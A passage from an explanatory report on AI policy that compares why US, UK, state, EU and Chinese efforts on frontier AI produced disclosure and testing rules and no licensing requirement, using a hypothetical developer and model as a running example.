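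Trump then signed an order on December 11 intended to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. California had recently passed SB 53, its disclosure law for frontier developers (Arroyo 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). Under the order, states whose laws conflicted with the administration's policy could lose some federal broadband funding, and the Justice Department was to challenge state laws in court. The order also called for a proposal asking Congress to set a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. States would keep their powers over child safety, data center infrastructure and their own use of AI (Moore & Van Allen, *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions*). The president cannot cancel a state law by signing an order, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts to get most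 of what it wanted.

The 99–1 vote removed the moratorium and left the states free to keep legislating. Senators opposed the moratorium for many reasons, including states' rights and the protection of children and musicians. Most of them had never supported a license, and the vote was not an endorsement of strict federal regulation.

### Did the public oppose licensing?

Cruz told the May 2025 hearing that AI had been a "sleeper issue" in the 2024 elections and that voters wanted policies focused on innovation and adoption. But polls do not show that the public was hostile to regulation.

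In January 2023, months before the first Senate hearing, Monmouth University asked Americans whether they favored having a federal agency regulate the use of AI, similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. Fifty-five percent were in favor and 41 percent were against. The mention of approval makes the question fairly close to licensing, but respondents could have said yes while thinking of medical software or facial recognition rather than general-purpose models.

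Pollsters later asked broader questions. In Pew Research Center results published in April 2025, 58 percent of respondents were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent were more concerned that it would go too far. That spring, 80 percent of respondents told Gallup they preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. In the same survey, 72 percent said independent experts should test AI for safety.

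The Pew and Gallup polls make public opposition an unlikely cause of Congress's inaction, but they don't show that most Americans wanted a license. Pew and Gallup did not ask whether a company should need government permission to release a model, and their questions did not mention likely drawbacks such as delays or less competition. A respondent could support testing and still oppose a license, since testing can be required without giving the government power to block a release.

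Polls like these are also a poor measure of how much voters care. If people favor AI regulation but choose candidates because of prices or immigration, a senator can ignore their views on AI with little risk of losing their votes.

### Which explanations fit the record?

The best-supported explanation is that senators never agreed on licensing in 2023 and 2024, when its supporters had their best chance. Trump's election then made a federal license much less likely. The other common explanations each account for part of what happened but leave out something important.

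Schumer's group acknowledged that AI did not fit neatly within any single committee's jurisdiction. For example, Blumenthal and Hawley held their hearings in a Judiciary subcommittee, but three of the four Senate bills described earlier went to the Commerce Committee. Cruz chaired that committee from January 2025 and could decline to schedule a bill he disliked. Even a bill that got past him would normally have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. In 2023 and 2024, Democrats and their allies had only 51 Senate seats, and Republicans controlled the House.

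These obstacles affected much milder proposals too. Cantwell complained in 2025 that seven bills the Commerce Committee had approved the year before, on matters such as technical standards and scholarships, had all stalled at the end of the session. She blamed Cruz for not being ready to negotiate. Still, in spring 2025 Congress passed a narrow AI law that both parties supported, the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes. The filibuster cannot explain why no licensing bill left committee, where a simple majority is enough.

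Trump's return to office explains why the reporting rules disappeared and federal policy turned toward removing restrictions. It does not explain why Congress passed no licensing law in the previous 14 months, when a Democrat was president and Democrats controlled the Senate. Party loyalty is not a complete explanation either, because some Republicans, including Hawley and Graham, supported licenses.

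**Lobbying.** Industry pressure is a poor explanation for Congress's inaction in 2023. IBM and others argued against licenses that year, but two of the most influential companies in the industry were asking for them. Pressure is a better explanation for 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft told Cruz that requiring prior approval would be a mistake. But he had already made up his mind, and the public record does not show that their testimony changed anyone's vote. Several large companies also failed that year to get Congress to override state AI laws. Lobbyists may still have been able to stop a licensing bill, because a chairman can block a bill by never bringing it up, while passing one takes a majority in both chambers.

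Competition with China dominated the 2025 hearing. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivaled some of the best American ones, and Altman told Cruz that the American lead was "not a huge amount of time." This helps explain why delay seemed riskier than it had two years earlier. But Altman had also warned about China in 2023, when he asked for a license, and Blumenthal and Hawley's framework combined licensing with strict limits on technology transfers to China. Fear of China could therefore lead a senator to support licensing or to oppose it.

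The dispute over a moratorium on state AI laws used up time and goodwill in 2025 that might have gone into a federal safety law. It also gave companies a reason to want some federal law, since they hoped to replace many state rules with one national standard. Congress might have offered them that standard in return for accepting licensing, but the moratorium's supporters were asking states to give up their laws without a federal safety regime to replace them. The dispute can't explain why no licensing law passed in 2023 or 2024, before it became the main issue.

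**Voluntary measures.** Some people hoped or feared that the White House commitments would make regulation seem less urgent. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* (2023), a newsletter article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the commitments could ease the pressure for "top-down control" if companies kept them in good faith. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, saw them as a first step that had to lead to binding rules (CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)).

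Blumenthal dismissed the commitments and published his licensing framework weeks later. They may have reassured less certain senators, though there is little direct evidence of this. After Biden's order was revoked in January 2025, there was no new push for licensing in Congress that spring, which suggests that the order had not been holding back demand for a law. Hawley and Blumenthal's next bill, introduced that September, required testing and left licensing for later study.

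One possible explanation is that Congress had no AI disaster to respond to. It gave the FDA power over new drugs only after the mass poisoning of 1937, and no AI system had caused a comparable disaster by December 2025. Supporters of licensing were therefore asking Congress to act on forecasts. The Take It Down Act fits this explanation because it dealt with harm that people had already suffered. But Congress does not always wait for an accident. In 1954 it required licenses for private nuclear reactors before any commercial reactor had opened in the United States, although the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown how destructive nuclear technology could be.

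## What happened to Britain's promised frontier AI bill?

In 2024 Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful AI models, then won an election with more than enough seats to pass them. By early December 2026 its government had not introduced a bill to create those rules. In 2023 a Labour politician had suggested licensing AI developers, but the party dropped the idea before taking office.

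### From a license to a testing duty

The Conservative government's March 2023 white paper left AI to existing regulators. A health regulator would deal with AI in hospitals, and a financial regulator with AI in banks. Each would apply the same five principles, including safety and fairness. Ministers planned no new law at first.

That June, about three weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, Lucy Powell, then Labour's digital spokesperson, proposed the much stricter step of requiring developers to have a license to build advanced models. She suggested medicines and nuclear power as examples to follow. She was mainly worried about the lack of rules on how companies built and controlled large language models, so her idea was closest to a development license. But she only suggested it in an interview with the Guardian, and she didn't specify a threshold or a safety standard.

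Peter Kyle took over Labour's technology policy in September 2023 and wanted a more modest law. According to PoliticsHome, he said Labour would turn the voluntary codes on frontier AI into law and make the leading developers disclose their safety data. Under such a law, a developer would have to share its test results but would not need permission to release the model.

Labour's election manifesto of June 2024 promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." In the King's Speech that July, when the monarch read out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers. Its list of bills for the session did not include one on AI.

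Kyle, by then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate the following year. He planned to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to turn the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, into a body independent of ministers. According to the legal publisher Chambers, the planned bill would have required companies to submit their models to the institute for evaluation.

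No published government text appears to have proposed a licensing requirement. The manifesto and the King's Speech were vague enough to allow one, but the plans Kyle described amounted to mandatory testing. Under those plans, Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, would have had to hand over Kestrel for testing. Because the government never published the bill, it is unclear whether Larkfield would have had to wait for the results before releasing it, or whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

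### The delays

Ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that the bill would not appear before the summer. In June the newspaper reported that Kyle now wanted a more comprehensive bill that also covered copyright, which would have to wait for the next session of Parliament.

Kyle left the job in a reshuffle that September, and Liz Kendall replaced him. By March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was arguing that UK AISI did not need additional statutory powers, since the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*).

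The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no frontier AI bill. Ministers instead announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let companies test new products, including AI, in regulatory sandboxes. In a House of Lords debate on June 4, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the omission "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation" (Hansard, 2026).

In the same debate the minister, Baroness Lloyd, said the government believed that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use." It had written to 19 regulators in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI. Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposed a single AI regulator, asked her why the government had changed its approach. She replied that AI was a general-purpose technology and that regulators understood the risks in their own sectors.

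Her answer is a reasonable case for regulating most AI by sector, but it does not explain the change. AI was already a general-purpose technology in 2024, when Labour proposed extra rules for only a handful of developers. After her answer, Lord Holmes of Richmond, the Conservative who had called the debate, asked what would happen in an area with no competent regulator. Frontier models have no such regulator, at least until a company puts one into a product that a regulator already covers.

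### What backbenchers and campaigners wanted

Lord Holmes introduced his own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023. It passed the Lords in May 2024 but lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. It is a private member's bill, meaning one proposed by a member who is not a minister, and such bills rarely pass without government support. The bill would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and find gaps between them. Companies would have to appoint AI officers, accept independent audits and keep records of the data and copyrighted works used in training, but they would not need the authority's approval to release a model.

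Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the Lords without a party, was more concerned about UK AISI's future. The institute is part of a government department, so ministers could close it or change its purpose overnight. He drafted a bill to make it an independent statutory body that would test advanced models before and after release and advise the government and Parliament. The bill did not win a place in the ballot that decides which private members' bills get priority.

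Other parliamentarians wanted stricter measures. Lord Watson of Invergowrie told the June debate that more than 100 members of the two Houses had joined a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI for binding regulation of the most powerful models. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed banning the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

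The most detailed demands came from outside the government. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to access models, require evidence of safety before release and restrict or halt deployment.

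| Proposal | Main powers or duties | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Government bill planned in 2024 | Companies submit models to UK AISI for testing | Unclear, because the government never published the text |
| Lord Holmes's bill | An authority to coordinate regulators; audits, AI officers and training records | It has no approval step for models |
| Lord Tarassenko's bill | UK AISI becomes permanent and independent, and gives advice | Only if ministers acted on the advice under another law |
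| Alex Sobel's bill | A ban on developing superintelligent AI | Yes, for any system covered by the ban |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | A regulator with access to models and the power to set release conditions | Yes, if the developer failed to meet the conditions |
| Business committee | Access to models, safety evidence before release, and a power to halt deployment | Yes |

The Ada Lovelace Institute's conditions for release could amount to a deployment license if a developer had to show in advance that it met them. The committee's power to halt deployment would be a blocking power, though its demand for safety evidence would put part of the burden on the developer.

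Baroness Harding, a Conservative, asked instead for a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on human embryology in the 1980s. Warnock's inquiry led to a law in 1990, six years after her report, under which a specialist authority licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. Harding wanted a careful public debate and did not propose licensing AI, but her precedent shows that such a debate can lead to licensing, though it may take years.

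### Should the testing institute have legal powers?

People often describe two different reforms as putting UK AISI on a statutory footing. One, which Lord Tarassenko proposed, would make the institute permanent and protect it from ministers, but could still leave it dependent on companies' consent. The other would give the institute, or a regulator working with it, the right to demand a model from its developer and act on the test results.

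The best evidence that the government needs a power to demand access to models is that some companies have refused it. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that in 2024 the Commons science committee found that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to examine some developers' models. The committee wanted the next government to name the companies responsible.

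Britain's access to frontier models had improved by 2026. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. Narayan told Reuters, as quoted in ITPro's *Reports*, that Britain's early access was "really, really unique", although he would consider compulsory testing if it became necessary. Baroness Lloyd said the institute had tested more than 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards as a result.

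This record supports the government's view that voluntary testing can work, but it mostly concerns companies that chose to cooperate. Lord Watson pointed out that Anthropic had itself chosen to withhold Mythos from the public, and that a company more interested in profit might not. The business committee also noted that cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The institute can then publish its concerns or warn ministers, but it cannot keep the model off the market.

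Access to models prevents harm only if somebody can act on the findings. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's analysis had not stopped xAI's chatbot, Grok, from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. She asked whether voluntary testing needed a review, and the minister mentioned "ongoing conversations on further policy," according to Westminster Brief. Grok is an imperfect example because many of the images were already illegal, and stronger enforcement might have dealt with them. A law that only required xAI to submit its model for tests might not have prevented them either.

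Opponents worry that compulsory testing would drive companies away. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so other laws or commercial decisions must explain its delays. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better guide to the possible effect of stricter regulation, though it too may reflect other differences, such as languages and consumer law.

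A stronger objection is that a British law might not secure access to the model. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. In July 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to advanced models in the preceding weeks (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). If the US government told a company not to share a model, British officials would still have to wait, even with a legal right to it.

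Britain could make access a condition of selling a model to British customers. This would put some pressure on a company that wanted those customers, but the company might launch elsewhere first. It would have little effect on an open-weight model that people in Britain could download from a foreign website. The power would therefore be most useful against an American company that sells its models in Britain and whose own government has not restricted them.

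### The position at the end of 2026

By October Andy Burnham had become prime minister and given Narayan a seat in the cabinet. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

In his October 12 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He could only ask this of them, because there was no frontier AI law to enforce it. The government said it would consider new protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, and would look at how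 companies could report serious incidents and near misses.

Later that month the government proposed a new clause for the cyber bill. Smith, a critic of the clause, reads it as allowing officials to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to run tests, with penalties for those that refuse. An AI developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

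Even on this broad reading, the clause would not create a license, because a developer could release a model without asking permission. It would also regulate frontier AI indirectly. A company normally becomes a supplier only once a customer uses its product, so officials would probably have more power over models already in service than over unreleased ones. A dangerous model that no essential service used might not be covered at all. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on November 24, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill four days later as still going through Parliament.

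The business committee concluded on November 18 that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. At the end of the month, Burnham warned that AI development could outpace human control, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He set out four principles, including human control and independent verification. But on December 1, Khan (2026) reported in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Burnham's government would still not commit to new AI laws.

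### Why the bill never came

If British ministers had agreed on a frontier AI bill, they could almost certainly have passed it. Labour had won more than 400 of the 650 seats in the Commons, and the House of Lords can delay most government bills but not block them permanently. The obstacles that stopped bills in Congress therefore do not explain what happened in Britain.

The official reasons are that sector regulators know their own fields and that the government should act against specific harms. Narayan made the second argument to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights when Baroness Chakrabarti asked about managing risks during design and development, according to a UK Parliament transcript. He said the government could regulate better when it knew which harms caused concern. That approach works well for sexual deepfakes, which ministers have banned, but is less helpful for a new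 model whose dangers nobody has yet discovered. The committee disagreed with his general approach in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complaining that the law does not target those who create AI systems.

The best-known unofficial explanation is that ministers wanted to stay close to Washington. Unnamed sources told the Guardian in February 2025 that the government was delaying the bill to align itself with the new Trump administration, and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The timing fits, because the delay became public a month after Trump took office and two weeks after Britain and the United States both refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit. However, the Trump administration took up pre-release review itself in June 2026. Within days, Lord Taylor of Warwick asked for a compulsory British version, but no such bill followed, so deference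 to Washington cannot be the whole explanation.

The desire for investment is easier to document because ministers talked about it openly. They wanted companies to build data centers in Britain, and Narayan told the business committee in July that he had negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips. He did not say that a safety law would have put that deal at risk. But the government was asking American companies for chips and early access to models, so it had reason to avoid a dispute with them over compulsory testing.

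The copyright dispute probably delayed the bill by at least a year. Musicians, writers and publishers were fighting plans to let AI companies train on their work without permission, and the Lords repeatedly amended a separate data bill in 2025 to protect them. Once Kyle decided to deal with copyright and safety together, safety rules for a handful of developers had to wait for a copyright settlement that affected every newspaper and record label in the country. Ministers could have avoided this delay by keeping the two subjects in separate bills.

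Kyle had already postponed his plan twice before he left, so the changes of minister matter less than they first appear to. Kendall and Narayan did not revive the plan.

Satisfaction with voluntary access is the best-supported reason there was no bill in 2026, because Narayan gave it himself when he said that UK AISI needed no more powers. It is a weaker explanation for 2024, when Kyle praised the institute's work but still wanted to make the voluntary agreements binding.

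Public opposition is unlikely to explain why the bill was not enacted. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported a YouGov poll in which 90 percent of respondents supported requiring companies to get approval before training a frontier model, in effect a development license. Support for strict rules may be weaker when people consider competition with other countries. Lord Clement-Jones cited Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89 percent wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, but only 48 percent rejected lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries.

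## Why do the laws that passed require disclosure instead of approval?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier models, but none requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Legislators in California and New York first passed bills that would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor signed the other only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The European Union kept tougher rules that require more than disclosure.

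### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes checks that began before training. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability," such as making it significantly easier to kill many people with a biological weapon or to do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If it could, it had to send a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, a certification made under penalty of perjury.

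A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and give the division a written safety plan. The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and the same ban applied to release after another round of tests. Hazardous capabilities included abilities that appear only when experts fine-tune a model, so Larkfield could hardly have certified Kestrel, the hypothetical model that raised novices' scores from 29 to 52 percent after fine-tuning.

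Even this version did not require a license, because Larkfield would have judged for itself whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and the division could not have approved or refused the model. A developer whose tests went well could submit its certificate up to 30 days after release.

The penalties were large, however. The attorney general could ask a court to order a model shut down or deleted, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If Kestrel had cost $200 million, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and then $60 million.

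Legislators weakened the bill over the summer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* describes amendments that put the division under a Board of Frontier Models, removed the special treatment for models certified as safe and added outside audits from 2028. In August, after suggestions from Anthropic and others, the Assembly abolished the division, dropped the perjury penalty and narrowed the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm occurred. The amended bill kept the board and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. According to Inside Global Tech, the board's nine members would have approved new regulations on compute thresholds and audits, due by January 2027.

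Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security," as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. He said that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill did not consider whether people were using a system in a risky setting.

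Newsom's objection was an argument for a broader law, but the one he signed a year later also covers only the largest models and puts its main duties only on companies with high revenue. His objection does not explain why the second law was weaker. The blogger thezvi noted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of the vetoed bill only required developers to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. The second law includes those requirements.

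### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of academics would help the state develop better rules. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and assessments by outside experts, but took no position on any particular bill. Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around these ideas, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as adopting key elements of the report.

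SB 53 then lost some of its own provisions. A version from the summer of 2025 would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but the final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, other late changes meant that only large developers would have to publish a safety plan, and that several kinds of incident would count only if they had hurt someone.

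Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His office presented it as a way to protect the public while the industry kept innovating (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers," whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments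 and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

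The strongest provision in SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. Suppose Larkfield, with revenue of $2 billion, had promised not to release any model that raised novices' scores by more than 5 percentage points. Kestrel with fine-tuning raised them by 23 points, so selling it would break the promise and the law. But Larkfield wrote the promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. If it had set the limit at 30 points from the start, it could have released the model the same day it posted a summary of the result on its website.

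### New York's ban on unsafe releases

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it contained a direct ban. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The ban also covered a developer's own use of a model, so it could have applied to a model kept in-house. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

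The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, or asked a court for an injunction. This would have been a power to block a release rather than a licensing requirement, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable.

The bill had already lost some provisions by then. An earlier New York State Senate draft required annual independent audits and protected employees who reported dangers. It also required a company to write a safety plan before training its first very large model.

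Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, since the ban did not specify how much risk was unreasonable, and a developer might have learned the answer only in court. Legislators replaced nearly the whole text instead of defining the standard more precisely. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new version as closely tracking California's law.

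Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the ban on unsafe releases and the clause on injunctions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers still have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

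One new clause requires registration, though it resembles a license. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact people. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, in addition to its share of the office's costs.

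The amended law is also stronger than California's because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write regulations and may consider adding reporting or publication requirements. The office could therefore demand more information about a model like Kestrel without new legislation, but it has no express authority to keep the model off the market.

### Illinois adds an audit

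Two other states already had similar laws when Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Its definitions and most of its duties match theirs, but it also requires annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) emphasizes. The duty to file a disclosure statement begins on January 1, 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

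The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets rules to keep auditors independent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and employ or hire people who understand the safety of frontier models. Its report must explain whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

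This audit could expose a company that ignored its own framework. If Larkfield had promised a limit of 5 points and released a model that exceeded it, an auditor would probably notice. But if the framework allowed 30 points, the auditor could find Larkfield fully compliant, because the law requires the auditor to assess compliance, not whether Kestrel is safe. The timing also limits what an audit can prevent, since a company that released a model every three weeks would put out about 17 between annual audits.

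| Law or bill | Models covered | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty | Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, March 2024 version | Above 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | 72 hours | 10% of development cost excluding labor, then 30% | Yes |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations | 15 days | $1 million | No |
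| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing, plus some models trained from these | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

All three enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

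The similarity is partly deliberate. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Once California had a law, governors elsewhere could avoid conflicting requirements by copying it, which made the weaker of California's two bills the starting point for other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws now amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release their models nationwide. Congress could still override them, as some members tried to do in 2025.

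### Europe's rules go further

The European Union's AI Act came close to having no binding rules for frontier models. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, with no sanctions at first. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying technology, much as IBM had recommended to the US Senate. France and Germany also had startups to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The European Parliament insisted on legal duties, and the compromise that December kept them for all general-purpose models, with additional duties for those that pose "systemic risk."

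The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Kestrel would exceed that threshold 18 times over. Larkfield would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it would. Larkfield could argue that Kestrel did not pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission could also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk.

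Some of the resulting duties concern disclosure. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. But developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. In California, a company that published Kestrel's 52 percent result and followed its own framework would have complied with SB 53. In Europe, it would also have had to reduce the danger, for example by restricting fine-tuning.

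The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted with companies, researchers and campaigners, and that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it promise to set criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. They generally have to bring in independent evaluators, and they give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally before it goes on the market. They have 2 to 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on its type.

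The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the code does not create a license. The code is also voluntary, although a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Developers of new models have had to comply with these rules since August 2, 2025, but under the act's timetable the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. As of December 2026, it can demand documents and get access to a model to evaluate it. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

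The act calls these orders "requests," but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. A single violation of SB 53 would cost the same company at most $1 million.

Europe therefore imposes safety duties and lets officials block a model, though they would normally do so after release. The burden of proof is closer to that of New York's original bill than to that of a license. If Kestrel's tests were inconclusive, Larkfield could still put it on the European market, and the Commission would need grounds to intervene. A withdrawal could end Larkfield's sales in Europe within days, but it would not remove copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

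### China's approval before launch

China does require something like a license for public chatbots. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilizing people. The regulations call this a filing, but in practice officials test the service and can withhold registration, much as American officials can refuse to "register" a pesticide. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August 2023, after receiving clearance.

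A 2024 technical standard, which later became a national standard, defines what the assessment measures. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as inciting people to subvert state power. Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden test questions and no more than 5 percent of the permitted ones.

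By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed China's national registration, which suggests that a government can review general-purpose models before launch. But Chinese officials are mostly checking answers against rules they already know. Finding out whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen requires long experiments, and the Chinese standard sets no passing mark for that risk. Kestrel might pass the Chinese assessment easily if it avoided political topics, even with fine-tuning switched on.

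The registration rule is also only a deployment license for public services. A company can train a model or use it internally without registering. This may be one reason the rule has not stopped Chinese developers from approaching the frontier. Their progress is weak evidence about how a development license or a months-long review would affect developers.

### The case for disclosure

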